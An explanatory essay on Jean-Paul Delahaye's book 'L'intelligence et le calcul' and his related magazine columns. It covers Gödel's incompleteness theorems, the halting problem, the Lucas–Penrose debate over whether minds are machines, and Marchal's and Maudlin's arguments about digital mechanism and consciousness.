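# Jean-Paul Delahaye's "L'intelligence et le calcul" (2002): Gödel's theorem, machine minds and the limits of computation

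## What is the book, and what does a reader need to know to follow it?

*L'intelligence et le calcul: de Gödel aux ordinateurs quantiques* ("Intelligence and computation: from Gödel to quantum computers") is a popular-science book by the French computer scientist Jean-Paul Delahaye. The Paris publisher Belin published it in 2002. It has 192 pages and belongs to the *Bibliothèque Pour la science*, a series linked to *Pour la science*, the French edition of *Scientific American*. The title points to questions that Delahaye has written about for decades: whether thinking is a kind of computation, whether a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 rules out machine minds, what no computer can do, and whether quantum computers, which calculate with quantum states, change the answer.

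Delahaye was born in 1952 and trained as a mathematician, earning a state doctorate in 1982, before turning to computer science. He made his career in Lille, where he was a professor until 2013. He took an early interest in logic for artificial intelligence, and his textbook *Outils logiques pour l'intelligence artificielle* ("Logical tools for artificial intelligence") had reached its third edition by 1988. In a 2015 interview with the bulletin of the French computing society, he recalled sending an article to the magazine *Pour la science* in October 1990, though he knew nobody there. After some reworking, it appeared in January 1991. He then wrote one article a quarter, later one every two months, and from 1998 one a month, under the heading "Logique et calcul". By 2015 he had written about 250, spending some forty hours on each. He chose the subjects himself and was happy to call the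 result intellectual tourism, but the work sometimes led to research. He first learned the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, later his main field, while preparing a popular article. He was still writing the column in August 2024, when *L'hypercalcul est-il paradoxal ?* discussed hypercomputation, a hypothetical form of computation that would obtain results no ordinary computer could.

The French mathematical society gave Delahaye its d'Alembert prize in 1998 for his popular writing, especially a book on the number π. *L'intelligence et le calcul* appeared four years later, so the prize doesn't show how readers received it. No review, citation or later edition of the book has been found. Two libraries at the University of Nantes hold a copy, one a mathematics library and the other at a technological institute.

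The book may collect Delahaye's magazine columns, which would fit his habits, but this is uncertain. *La logique, un aiguillon pour la pensée* ("Logic, a spur to thought"), which he published in the same series in 2012, is presented as a collection of magazine articles. An earlier volume in the series, *Logique, informatique et paradoxes* (1995), has a chapter on realism in mathematics and physics with the same title as an article he published in 1991. The catalogue records for the 2002 book don't describe it as a collection, and they include no summary or chapter list. The entry at Delahaye's own laboratory has only the words "No abstract". The columns are therefore the firm evidence for his views on these subjects, but we can only guess which of them the book repeats.

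### A formal system made of strokes

Gödel's theorem is about formal systems. A formal system consists of formulas (strings of symbols that count as well formed), axioms (formulas accepted without proof) and rules of inference for deriving new formulas from old ones. All three must be simple enough for a machine to check a proof.

Delahaye's *Pour la Science* column for November 1999, *Les propositions indécidables* ("Undecidable propositions"), has an example small enough to work through by hand. A formula is a group of strokes, a lozenge, a second group of strokes, an equals sign and a third group, as in `|| ◊ ||||| = |`. It may also have the word NON ("not") in front of it, once or several times. The axioms are all the formulas without NON in which the three groups are the same size. There are four rules:

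- Rule A swaps the two groups in front of the equals sign.
- Rule B adds to the middle group as many strokes as there are in the left-hand group.
- Rule C adds one or more strokes to the last group, or takes some away, and puts NON in front of the result.
- Rule D puts NON NON in front of a formula.

A proof is a list of formulas, each of which is either an axiom or the result of applying a rule to something earlier in the list. With numerals in place of the groups of strokes, Delahaye's sample proof runs like this:

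| Step | Formula | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 ◊ 1 = 1 | axiom |
| 2 | 1 ◊ 2 = 1 | rule B on step 1 |
| 3 | 2 ◊ 1 = 1 | rule A on step 2 |
| 4 | 2 ◊ 3 = 1 | rule B on step 3 |
| 5 | 2 ◊ 5 = 1 | rule B on step 4 |
| 6 | NON 2 ◊ 5 = 2 | rule C on step 5 |

Anyone can check these six lines without knowing what they mean. Their meaning is assigned separately, by reading a ◊ b = c as "c is the greatest common divisor of a and b", the largest whole number that divides both. Step 5 then means that 2 and 5 have no common divisor bigger than 1, and step 6 means that their greatest common divisor is not 2.

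Rule B is safe because a number that divides both a and b also divides a + b, and a number that divides both a and a + b also divides b. The pairs (a, b) and (a, a + b) therefore have the same common divisors. The proof is in effect Euclid's method for finding a greatest common divisor, run backwards. Starting from 5 and 2, repeatedly subtracting the smaller number from the larger gives 3 and 2, then 1 and 2, then 1 and 1. Every pair of positive whole numbers reduces in this way to two equal numbers, and an axiom covers that case. So every true formula without NON has a proof. If a formula gives the wrong divisor, rule C derives its negation from the formula with the right one, and rule D handles longer strings of NON.

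This makes the system complete: for every formula F, it proves either F or NON F. (Delahaye's wording of rule C does need one restriction, to formulas without NON. Otherwise step 6 would yield NON NON 2 ◊ 5 = 3, while step 5 yields NON 2 ◊ 5 = 3, and the system would contradict itself.)

Completeness is easy to achieve here because the language can express so little. Each formula is about one pair of particular numbers, and a short calculation settles it. There is no way to write "for every number", so one cannot state in this system that there are infinitely many primes.

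Delahaye suggests removing just one axiom, 2 ◊ 2 = 2. The statement 4 ◊ 6 = 2 is then still true, but it becomes undecidable, meaning that the reduced system can prove neither it nor its negation.

### Gödel's two theorems

An undecidable statement of this kind results from a missing axiom, and mathematicians knew a famous case long before Gödel. Euclid's geometry includes the axiom that exactly one parallel to a line passes through any point outside it. For centuries people tried to derive this from the other axioms, until an 1868 proof, which Delahaye credits to Eugenio Beltrami, showed that it was impossible. Mathematicians could settle the question by adding the parallel axiom or one of its rivals, depending on which geometry they wanted. Gödel showed that adding axioms to arithmetic in this way will always leave some statements undecidable.

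Gödel's first theorem, as Delahaye carefully states it, is that every effective formal system in which one can do arithmetic is either inconsistent or incomplete. "Arithmetic" here means the elementary theory of the whole numbers, with addition and multiplication. A system is effective if an algorithm can recognise its axioms. It is inconsistent if it proves both a statement and its negation. By the usual rules of logic, it then proves every statement and is therefore worthless.

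Popular accounts often leave out "effective", and without it the theorem is false. Delahaye shows this with a construction. He starts from a consistent system, numbers all its formulas and goes through them in order, adding a formula as an axiom whenever the system built so far can neither prove nor refute it. Continued to infinity, this produces a consistent system with no undecidable statements. But no algorithm can tell which formulas are its axioms, so nobody could check a proof in it, and it is useless as a formal system. Adding only the undecidable statements that Gödel's method supplies, one after another without end, does give a usable system, but that system has undecidable statements of its own.

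Gödel coded formulas and proofs as numbers, so that a statement about numbers can also be a statement about what a system proves. He could then construct, for a given system, a statement G that amounts to "this system cannot prove this sentence". G is called the system's Gödel sentence. Suppose the system proved G. It is strong enough to check that proof using arithmetic, so it would also prove that G has a proof. But that is what the negation of G asserts, so the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore does not prove G, and since that is what G asserts, G is true. The truth of G depends on the system's consistency. To show that the system does not prove the negation of G either, Gödel had to assume slightly more than consistency. J. Barkley Rosser, an American logician, removed the extra assumption in 1936 with a cleverer sentence.

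The second theorem concerns a system's own consistency. The statement "This system is consistent" can also be coded in arithmetic, but an effective, consistent system with enough arithmetic cannot prove that statement about itself. Delahaye goes slightly further and counts the statement among the system's undecidable ones. That is true of the systems mathematicians normally use, if they prove only truths about the whole numbers, but the theorem guarantees only that the system cannot prove the statement. Some unusual consistent systems prove the false statement that they are inconsistent.

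Neither theorem produces a statement that is unprovable in every system. A statement is undecidable only relative to a particular system. If G is added as an axiom, the enlarged system proves it in one line, though that system then has a new Gödel sentence. Delahaye quotes at length the philosopher Jacques Bouveresse, who considers the belief in absolutely undecidable statements the worst and most common misreading of Gödel. Bouveresse mockingly advises philosophers who want to apply the theorem in other fields never to look at the proof.

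Delahaye contrasts these results with a positive one that Gödel obtained two years earlier, in 1929. For pure logic, the general rules of reasoning with "and", "not", "for every" and "there exists", there are formal systems that prove all the valid formulas and nothing else. It follows that a machine can check mathematical reasoning. Delahaye rightly finds it strange that reasoning in general, for all its abstractness, fits into a formal system while the truths about the whole numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on do not.

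### Turing machines and the halting problem

"Effective" depends on the notion of an algorithm, which had no agreed definition in 1931. Delahaye's next column, *Promenade au pays des indécidables* (December 1999), credits Gödel, Alan Turing, Emil Post and Stephen Kleene with developing, from the 1930s on, the theory of computation that supplied one.

In a paper he submitted in 1936, Turing described a very simple imaginary machine. It has a tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol, and a head that sits over one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of internal states. For each combination of state and symbol under the head, a finite table specifies which symbol to write, whether to move left or right, and which state to go into next, or else to stop. A Turing machine can in principle compute anything an ordinary computer can, and its tape never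 runs out, whereas a real computer's memory does. A result is computable if some Turing machine obtains it in a finite number of steps.

A program that stops when it finds an even number greater than 2 will finish at once, but one that stops only when it finds an odd number divisible by 2 will run for ever. The halting problem is to find a single program that, given the text of any program and any input, correctly reports in a finite time whether the given program would eventually stop on that input.

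No such program exists. To prove this, suppose one did, and call it H. H could then be used to write another program, D, which takes the text of a program P as its input. D first runs H to find out whether P would stop if given its own text as input. If the answer is yes, D goes into an endless loop. If it is no, D stops. When D is given its own text, it therefore loops for ever if H's answer is that D stops, and stops if H's answer is that D runs for ever. H is wrong in both cases, which contradicts the assumption that it always gives the right answer.

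Programmers show every day that particular programs will stop, but the proof rules out a single method that works for all programs.

Incompleteness follows quickly from the unsolvability of the halting problem, by a route different from Gödel's own. Statements of the form "program P stops on input x" can be coded in arithmetic, as Gödel coded proofs. If an effective formal system were complete and proved only true statements of arithmetic, a computer could list its proofs one by one until it found a proof that P stops on x or a proof that it does not. Completeness guarantees that it would find one. This would solve the halting problem, so no such system exists. The argument assumes that the system proves only truths, which is more than the modern form of Gödel's theorem requires, but it shows why limits on proof and limits on computation are connected.

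### A machine with a mind, or a mind that is a machine

In 1991 the computer scientist Terry Winograd published an essay called "Thinking machines: Can there be? Are we?". Bournez, Dowek, Gilleron and colleagues quote it at the start of a survey of computability and logic for artificial intelligence, to show how far the field's own pioneers disagreed. Winograd had come to find more truth in the critics than in the enthusiasts. His title contains two questions, whether thinking machines are possible and whether we are thinking machines, and people who argue about Gödel and computers often treat them as one.

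"Can there be?" is the question of strong AI, the thesis that a suitably programmed computer would have a mind and not merely imitate one. "Are we?" is the question of mechanism, the thesis that human beings, including their minds, are machines. Someone can accept either thesis without the other. They may think a computer could have a mind, but that human minds depend on some physical process that no program reproduces. Or they may think the brain is entirely a machine, but a biological one, and that a program copying its operations would leave out whatever makes it conscious.

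So an argument against one thesis may not refute the other. The Lucas–Penrose argument, that human mathematicians can see truths no machine can prove, is directed against mechanism. Even if it succeeded, a computer might still have a mind, though not one like a mathematician's. Delahaye is mostly interested in the second question. The line under the title of *Le monde des machines* ("The world of machines"), his January 1998 column, is an invitation to consider seriously the hypothesis that we are computers. This is the digital form of mechanism, in which the machine is a program of the kind our computers run.

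## Does Gödel's theorem show that a mind is not a machine?

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that it does. He read his paper to the Oxford Philosophical Society in October 1959 and published it two years later. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, reasons as follows:

1. A machine has a limited number of kinds of operation and starts from a limited number of built-in assumptions. We can write down the assumptions as axioms and the operations as rules of inference. Whatever the machine can produce as true is then a theorem of some formal system.
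2. A machine that models a mind must be able to produce truths of arithmetic, because minds can. It must also be consistent.
3. Gödel's theorem therefore applies to the machine's system. The system has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce as true.
4. We, standing outside the system, can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the sentence is true.
5. So a mind can do something that this machine cannot, and the machine is not a complete model of a mind.
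6. The same holds for any other machine that anyone cares to specify, so no machine is a complete model of a mind.

Lucas claimed that minds are different from machines, not that they are better. He granted that machines outdo us in many ways and that the question they fail on is niggling, but a single difference is enough to show that two things are not the same. Alan Turing had already objected, in 1950, that a human who outdoes one machine in this way has not beaten all machines at once. Lucas answered with a game in which the mechanist first names a definite machine and Lucas then finds its Gödel sentence. The mechanist may add this sentence to the machine as an axiom, but the improved machine has a Gödel sentence of its own. Mechanism requires a mind to be one particular machine, so Lucas needs to beat machines only one at a time.

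### A computer can build the sentence too

Delahaye dismisses all such arguments in a few lines of his December 1999 column in *Pour la Science*. Gödel's method of building an undecidable statement from the description of a system is mechanical, so a computer can follow it. In Delahaye's view, this makes attempts to use Gödel's theorem to prove that no machine could simulate a human being worthless. He thinks the theorem doesn't settle whether such a simulation is possible, and that if artificial intelligence can exist, its achievements will prove it.

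This reply is inadequate as it stands, and Lucas had considered it in 1961. He imagined a machine with a "Gödelizing operator", which constructs the Gödel sentence of its own system, asserts it, does the same for the enlarged system, and so on without end. This is still a machine, and it corresponds to a formal system with an infinite list of extra axioms, all produced by one rule. That system has a Gödel sentence that the operator never reaches. Besides, Lucas claims that we see the Gödel sentence to be true, and a machine can construct a sentence without establishing it, just as a computer can print "2 + 2 = 5".

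Gödel's reasoning shows that if the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. A machine can show this too, because the system itself can prove this conditional statement, a fact on which Gödel's second theorem depends. To conclude that the Gödel sentence is true, a human or a machine would also have to know that the system is consistent. Delahaye's reply needs this additional point, which the American philosopher Hilary Putnam had made decades earlier.

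### Who knows that the machine is consistent?

Lucas, in *Satan stultified* (2003), a reprint of a 1968 article, sets out Putnam's objection. It depends on the difference between two statements:

- I can see that, if the machine is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true.
- If the machine is consistent, I can see that its Gödel sentence is true.

Nobody disputes that we can see that if a formal system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. But Lucas needs a different claim, that if the system is consistent, we can see that its Gödel sentence is true, and this doesn't follow. Similarly, I can see that if the lottery ticket in a sealed envelope has the winning number, it is worth a fortune. But even if it does have the winning number, I can't see that it is worth a fortune until I open the envelope. We have good reasons to believe that the usual axioms of arithmetic are consistent, but we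 may have none for a system as complex as a human mind.

One of Lucas's answers is that the mechanist must supply the missing premise. In a 1990 lecture, reprinted as Lucas (2003), *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, he compares the contest to a two-stage examination. Only a consistent machine is a serious candidate for being a mind, so the mechanist must vouch for its consistency before the contest starts. Alternatively, Lucas asks the mechanist whether the machine can prove its Gödel sentence. If it can, it is inconsistent and will prove anything, unlike a mind. If it cannot, there is something it cannot prove, so it is consistent, and Lucas can conclude that the Gödel sentence is true.

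But Lucas now gets help that he denies the machine. As the philosopher David Chalmers points out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995), a system can learn from outside that it is consistent and then conclude, without contradiction, that its Gödel sentence is true. Gödel's theorem only rules out a proof from the system's own axioms and rules. Given the same assurance as Lucas, the machine could draw the same conclusion.

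Lucas also maintained that we know we are consistent. People do contradict themselves, and Putnam suggested that they might be inconsistent machines. Lucas replied that an inconsistent system proves everything, while people are selective about what they assert and withdraw a claim when they notice a contradiction, so he called them fallible rather than inconsistent. He also considered a machine with a hidden inconsistency that, whenever it has proved both a statement and its negation, discards the one with the longer proof. Lucas thought this machine was not a model of a rational mind, because it would accept a form of argument on one occasion and reject it on another merely to avoid a contradiction.

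This fairly describes how reasonable people behave. But step 4 of the argument requires knowing that one particular, enormous system is free of contradictions, and resolving to remove contradictions as they turn up doesn't give us that knowledge. Lucas himself called our belief in our own consistency an act of faith.

In his 1967 paper *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (reprinted in 2003), the Princeton philosopher Paul Benacerraf worked out exactly what the theorem excludes. He takes the set of everything he can prove, together with whatever follows from it by elementary logic. Since he can prove only truths, the set is consistent. He then supposes that there is a machine meeting three conditions: he can prove that it is adequate for arithmetic, he can prove that everything it proves belongs to his set, and it can prove everything in his set. These conditions lead to a contradiction, but this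 shows only that they cannot all hold together. The third condition contains the mechanist's claim, which can still be true if one of the other two is false. Benacerraf concludes that he may be a Turing machine with a program so complex that he cannot find out which machine he is. Even if someone showed him the program, he could not prove both that it was adequate for arithmetic and that all its theorems were among his own.

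Lucas made two objections to this. First, he thought that a mechanist who won't say which machine I am has said nothing worth worrying about. Second, and worse in his view, the mechanist claims that I am some machine even though I can show, for each particular machine, that I am not that one. The second objection assumes what Benacerraf denies, that I could produce this proof for every machine, including the one that I am. As for the first, someone who holds that the brain works according to laws a computer could follow has made a substantial claim about brains, even if no one ever writes the program down.

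### Penrose supposes that he is the machine

Roger Penrose, a mathematician and physicist at Oxford, revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and tried to rule out the possibility that the mind runs an unknown program. He argued that mathematicians don't defer to rules they could never understand, because each step of a proof must come down to something simple and obvious. If an algorithm lay behind their judgements, they would therefore be able to understand it and see that it was sound, meaning that it yields only truths. They could then use Gödel's theorem to find a truth that the algorithm couldn't prove. But this argument confuses the steps of a proof with the brain processes that make those steps seem obvious. Each step may be simple even if the program a brain uses to check it is too long for anyone to grasp.

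*Shadows of the Mind* (1994) concludes more cautiously that mathematicians do not discover truths by using an algorithm they could know to be sound. Chalmers accepts this. Mathematicians might still use a sound algorithm without being able to know that it is sound. Penrose finds that far-fetched, because such an algorithm would have to deal correctly with questions beyond the standard axioms of set theory, and answering those would not have helped our remote ancestors survive. He thinks it more likely that natural selection favoured a general, non-computational ability to understand.

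Chalmers objects that Penrose imagines the algorithm as a list of axioms and rules that we could inspect one by one. A simulation of an entire brain would look very different. Logicians can convert such a simulation into an equivalent system of axioms and rules, but some of the rules may be as complicated as the original program.

The 1994 book also has a new argument, which most of its critics overlooked. Penrose (1996), replying to nine of them, restates it. "I am F" is here short for "the formal system F contains every method of proof that human beings could in principle use":

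1. Suppose that I am F.
2. Then F is sound, because I trust the methods of mathematical proof. Let F′ be F with the added assumption "I am F". On our supposition, F′ is sound too.
3. So the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, and F′ cannot prove it.
4. But I have just worked out that this sentence is true if I am F, and F′ is supposed to contain everything I can work out on that assumption.
5. This is a contradiction. So I am not F, and since F could be any system, I am not any of them.

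Lucas had to establish that a given machine was consistent, either by examining it or by asking the mechanist. Penrose infers the machine's soundness from the supposition that he is the machine. Lucas had already recast his argument in a similar way in 1968, supposing mechanism true and looking for an absurdity. But a machine can also reason from the supposition that it is consistent, so this alone does not distinguish Lucas from the machine. Penrose adds the supposition to the system as well. The resulting system, F′, has the same assumption as the human reasoner, which makes the comparison fair.

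Chalmers considers this argument much stronger than the earlier ones, but he thinks Penrose attributes the contradiction to the wrong assumption. With the help of Daryl McCullough, another of the nine critics, he shows that being certain of one's own consistency leads to a contradiction even without assuming that one is a machine. His argument applies to any reasoner that can do arithmetic, knows what it believes and how it draws conclusions, and is certain that its beliefs are consistent. We can use Gödel's method to construct a sentence K that amounts to "this reasoner does not believe K".

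Suppose the reasoner believed K. Because it knows its own beliefs, it would also believe that it believed K. But K is the statement that the reasoner does not believe K, so it would believe that too, and its beliefs would be inconsistent. The reasoner can work this out, so it knows that if its beliefs are consistent, it does not believe K. It is certain that they are consistent, so it concludes that it does not believe K. That conclusion is K itself, so the reasoner now believes K and its beliefs are inconsistent. This argument applies whether or not the reasoner is a computer. Chalmers concludes that we may be sound but cannot know it with complete certainty.

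Penrose answers that a reasoner can trust itself if it limits its assertions to a suitable class of statements. He chooses statements of the form "this Turing machine will never stop". Gödel sentences can take this form, since they amount to saying that a search for a certain proof will never succeed. Penrose then imagines a being that asserts statements of this kind when, and only when, they are true, which no machine could do. The sentence "I do not assert this sentence" falls outside the permitted class, so the being can believe in its own soundness without contradiction.

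That shows that complete self-trust is possible for a being that is not a machine. For a machine, the restriction does not help, because "this machine will never assert this sentence" is itself a statement about a computation that never stops. The argument then depends on whether human mathematicians are completely and justifiably certain that everything they would ever accept about such computations is true. If they are, they are not machines. But their ordinary confidence in proofs they have checked falls well short of this. Penrose replies that mathematicians' errors are correctable, and that he is concerned with an ideal of what they could perceive in principle. But it is hard to see how actual mathematicians could be certain that the ideal they aim for is sound in every case, including cases no one has yet thought of.

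### Always one step further

In Lucas's game, the mind can always go one step further than the machine. Delahaye's November 1999 column in *Pour la Science* describes two ways of extending a formal system that help to show what this ability would involve, though he doesn't apply them to minds.

One way is to add Gödel sentences endlessly, as Lucas's Gödelizing operator does. Delahaye compares this to trying to list all the whole numbers by listing the even ones, which produces an infinite list that omits every odd number. The mathematician can then add the Gödel sentence of the resulting system and begin again.

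Mathematicians number these further stages with Cantor's transfinite ordinals, which continue the count after all the whole numbers. Alonzo Church and Stephen Kleene showed that no program can produce names for all the ordinals. Naming the next one occasionally takes a new idea. Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, inferred that the mind might eventually run out of ideas, and so fail to outdo some machine. Lucas objects that Hofstadter is simply assuming that minds have the same limits as machines. This objection is fair, but Lucas needs to assume the opposite. By Lucas's own account, Turing also thought that recognising these ordinals takes intuition, but did not conclude that minds are not machines.

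The other way is to go through a list of all the formulas and add each one that is still undecidable when its turn comes. The resulting system is complete but not effective, because a computer can't always determine which formulas to add. It can search for a proof or a refutation of a formula, but if neither exists, the search never ends, and no algorithm can detect this in every case. A mind that could carry out this procedure would not be a machine, but we have no evidence that anyone can.

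Lucas noticed a further difficulty in 1961 when discussing a machine that settles undecidable questions in this way. The procedure adopts a formula or its negation, whichever comes first in the list. If the negation of a Gödel sentence comes first, the procedure adopts a false statement. The finished system would be consistent and would answer every question, but some of its answers about the whole numbers would be wrong.

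If a mind that always goes one step further takes its steps by a rule, some machine can take them all, and there is a Gödel sentence that neither can prove. If there is no such rule, the mind is not a machine, but this is what Lucas set out to prove. The philosopher Judson Webb, whom Lucas quotes in his 1990 lecture, argued that once the anti-mechanist's constructions are definite enough for us to be sure of them, a machine can carry them out. This dilemma is Delahaye's reply in its strongest form. Lucas answers that a mind can learn a style of argument without having a program for it, and can be reasonably confident of applying it to each new case. He admits that he cannot prove this to a determined mechanist, so his case rests on that confidence as well as on Gödel's theorem.

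### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel drew a weaker conclusion in a 1951 lecture. Either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are absolutely unsolvable problems about the whole-number solutions of equations, or both. To see why, suppose that some machine could produce exactly the mathematical truths that humans can prove. Since it would produce only truths, it would be consistent, so its Gödel sentence would be true but neither the machine nor any human could prove it. Humans could not refute the sentence either, because they prove only truths. Gödel's methods turn the sentence into a problem about equations, which no human could ever solve. So if humans can solve every problem of this kind, no machine can produce exactly the truths that they can prove.

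Gödel meant problems that the human mind could never solve by any means it could recognise as correct. These differ from the absolutely undecidable statements that Delahaye rejects, which would be unprovable in every formal system. Adding the answer to one of Gödel's problems as an axiom would not help, since nobody would know which answer to add. Whether such problems exist is still an open question.

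Gödel believed that minds surpass machines, partly because mathematicians keep finding stronger axioms for set theory, but he did not think he had proved it. Penrose reports that Gödel allowed that a theorem-proving machine equivalent to human mathematical understanding might exist. In Gödel's view, we might even discover such a machine by experience, but we could never be certain that it was sound. The logician Solomon Feferman, who corrected several technical errors in Penrose's *Shadows of the Mind*, drew attention to a similarly cautious reading. Feferman did not think that minds are computers either, but he thought Penrose's elaborate efforts to prove the point were largely wasted.

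The mathematician Giuseppe Longo made a different case against formal rules in 1999. He looked at how mathematicians prove theorems that cannot be proved from Peano's axioms, the usual axioms of arithmetic, so his argument did not need a mind that sees the truth of its own Gödel sentence. Delahaye's December column gives an example about sequences of branching diagrams called trees. The first tree may have at most n branches, the next at most n + 1, and so on, and no tree may fit inside a later one. For every n, such a sequence has a maximum length. This cannot be proved from Peano's axioms, but mathematicians have proved it by stronger methods. Longo argued that proofs of this kind rely on our grasp of infinity and of the order of the numbers, which comes from human experience of space and action, and not from manipulating symbols according to rules.

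This is a plausible account of why people accept such proofs, but it gives less reason to think that a machine could not produce them. As Delahaye notes, most of the known examples that Peano's axioms leave undecided are decidable in set theory, which is also a formal system, so a computer can find and check the proofs. Longo's argument concerns what it is to understand a proof, and that question might remain open even if a machine could prove every theorem a mathematician can.

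## Is thought a computation, and what would follow if it were?

Gödel's theorem leaves it possible that we are machines, so we can suppose that we are and see what follows. Delahaye does this in *Le monde des machines*, his January 1998 column for *Pour la Science*, which presents a theory by Bruno Marchal, a researcher at an artificial intelligence institute in Brussels. *L'intelligence et le calcul* reprints the column, on pages 94 to 101 according to Marchal's list of publications.

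Delahaye had an institutional connection to Marchal's work. He was deputy director of a computer science laboratory in Lille that had issued a research report by Marchal in 1997, and Marchal defended his thesis at Lille in 1998. Delahaye complains that universities would sooner accept a study of how the wind affects the sex lives of one-legged ants on Easter Island than a theory that mixes mathematics, physics and philosophy. But both he and Marchal treat mechanism as a hypothesis to explore. In *The Amoeba's Secret*, Marchal (2023) declines to defend it and only wants to know what it implies.

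### Monsieur Martin's new brain

In a thought experiment set in 2098, Monsieur Martin has an artificial kidney, lung, heart, arms, legs and skin, and noticed nothing odd after any of the operations. When tests show that his brain is diseased too, his doctor records its state and programs an equivalent, neuron by neuron, into a computer that fits inside his plastic skull. He wakes two hours later, feels much as before and goes home to his family. The hospital then discovers that a laboratory assistant made a mistake in the tests and the old brain is healthy, so the doctor puts it into a body identical to Monsieur Martin's. This Monsieur Martin also goes home and finds the other one there, and it is unclear which of them is the double.

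The first operation illustrates digital mechanism, the view that a precise enough description of a human being captures that person's mental identity, and that at this level of detail the mind works like a program, by manipulating zeros and ones. Marchal (2004), in *The Origin of Physical Laws and Sensations*, expresses this view as a willingness to say yes to the doctor. The right level might be neurons, molecules or something finer, and Marchal holds that nobody can know which. A failed operation would therefore not refute the hypothesis, since the doctor might have copied in too little detail.

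A program that reproduced Monsieur Martin's behaviour perfectly would not prove that thought is a computation, because it would tell his wife that it felt fine whether or not it felt anything. The story illustrates the premise but gives no evidence for it.

### Moon or Mars?

If a description captures a person, a machine could scan a traveller on Earth, destroy the body and radio the description to the Moon, where another machine would rebuild the traveller. Now suppose machines on both the Moon and Mars receive the signal and rebuild the traveller. Before leaving, the traveller asks, "Will I find myself on the Moon or on Mars?" Nothing favours either place, so the best answer is a 50% chance of each.

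Delahaye stresses how strange this is. Physicists have proposed hidden-variable theories to restore determinism to quantum mechanics, but no such theory would help here. The traveller may know every law of physics and every detail of the equipment and still be unable to predict what they will experience next.

One might reply that there is nothing left to predict, since the traveller already knows that one person will be on the Moon and one on Mars. Standish (2016), in *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited*, a sympathetic analysis of Marchal's reasoning, even calls the question ill-posed. Marchal avoids the difficulty by having the traveller carry a diary, which the machines copy too. No diary will contain the entry "I am in both places". If every copy makes a similar trip again, ten times in all, there will be 1,024 diaries, and only two of them will record the same destination every time.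 Most will look like a series of coin tosses. This gives the 50% a clear meaning, even if we doubt that "I" refers to just one of the future travellers.

If a third machine secretly intercepts the signal and rebuilds the traveller on Saturn, the chance of each destination falls to a third. But if a machine stores the signal and produces another copy every hour for ever, Delahaye says that no probability can be assigned to being copy number 1,432. If every copy had the same nonzero chance, the chances would add up to more than 100%, and if every copy had a zero chance, they would add up to zero.

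Marchal's own version of the argument includes further variations. A delay before one of the copies appears makes no difference, because the traveller can't notice it. The original may stay alive in Brussels and count as one of the copies. The machine may also rebuild the traveller inside a computer simulation, provided that it supplies the right signals to the senses.

### A program that runs every program

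The next step needs a program that Marchal calls the universal dovetailer (Delahaye's *déployeur universel*). It orders all possible programs by length, and alphabetically within each length. It runs the first program for one second, then the first and second for a second each, then the first three, and so on, in the pattern 1, 12, 123, 1234. The programs have to take turns because some never stop, and the first of these would block all the rest if each program had to finish before the next could start. Nobody can exclude all the endless programs beforehand, because the halting problem has no solution.

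Such programs are easy to write, and Marchal has written some. Delahaye notes that one always has to switch them off before anything interesting happens. Program number *n* completes its first second after *n*(*n* + 1)/2 seconds. The millionth program, which is only nineteen digits long in a language of zeros and ones, takes nearly 16,000 years to reach that point.

Suppose a dovetailer ran for ever. If digital mechanism is true, it would eventually reach a program that matches your brain at this moment, including the nerve signals now arriving from your eyes and ears. It would run that program for a second, switch to others, and come back later for another second. You would not notice the gaps. The dovetailer would run every possible mind, each infinitely often. Delahaye compares this with Borges's *Library of Babel*, which contains every possible book, except that the dovetailer would reproduce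 experiences and not just descriptions of them.

Delahaye admits that it is hard to seriously believe any of this. Digital mechanism, though far from proven, didn't seem so absurd, so he asks whether the argument relies on another, unstated assumption. He concludes that it assumes functionalism. What matters about a program that calculates prime numbers is the same whether it runs on a PC or a Macintosh, and functionalism holds that minds are also independent of the hardware that runs them. The dovetailer contains minds only if functionalism is true.

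Delahaye thinks that rejecting functionalism would mean going back to vitalism, the old belief that living things owe their powers to something unique to life, but this doesn't follow. In *Computation and Consciousness*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin (1989) quotes John Searle's suggestion that the mind's ability to think about things may depend on its biochemistry, as lactation and photosynthesis do. A perfect computer simulation of lactation produces no milk, and one needn't be a vitalist to say so. A sceptic can therefore accept that the brain is a machine, and even that a computer could predict everything it does, and still deny that the dovetailer contains anyone.

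### Olympia's toothache

So far there has always been a computer doing the running. Marchal's next step is to remove it. Most people who accept functionalism also assume that a mind needs some piece of matter to realise it, a view that philosophers call physical supervenience. Delahaye reports that Marchal, after a long analysis, found the two incompatible, and that Maudlin came to the same conclusion. He doesn't explain how. Maudlin's argument concerns three claims:

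1. Running the right program on the right input is enough to produce a particular experience, say a toothache.
2. Nothing can have the experience unless it is performing a non-trivial computation.
3. The experience depends on the physical activity going on at the time. An idle object that never affects the machine can't start or stop a toothache.

Maudlin imagines a machine, Klara, that runs the toothache program and stores its data in water troughs, full for 1 and empty for 0. He works out in advance which troughs Klara will visit, in what order, and what it will do to each, then lines them up in that order. He then builds a second machine, Olympia, which at first is only an arm that travels once along the row, filling and emptying the troughs just as Klara would have done. The arm would make the same movements whatever the troughs contained, so it is not computing in any meaningful sense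 and, by claim 2, has no toothache.

Next he fits each trough with a float, and chains the float to a copy of Klara that a block of wood has jammed at the corresponding step. If a trough holds the wrong amount of water, the float moves, the chain pulls out the block, and that copy of Klara takes over. Olympia will now respond correctly to any input, so it is running the program and, by claim 1, has a toothache. But on the actual input every trough holds the expected amount, so no float moves and no copy of Klara turns a gear. Olympia's activity is the same as before, when there was no toothache, which contradicts claim 3. Or suppose the chains slowly rust. The toothache should stop on the day they become too weak to pull out the blocks, although nothing has ever pulled on the chains.

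Maudlin keeps claim 3 and concludes that running a program is not enough for consciousness. Marchal keeps claim 1 and gives up the idea that experience depends on physical activity. Delahaye cites Maudlin in support of Marchal but doesn't mention that Maudlin drew the opposite conclusion. Maudlin does not reject every kind of functionalism, however. His argument does not rule out that a brain made of silicon or water pipes could be conscious if its parts acted on one another as neurons do. A sceptic can agree with him that the mind depends on how the causes actually at work are organised, whatever they are made of. This view is still functionalism, but it requires every mind to have a working physical basis.

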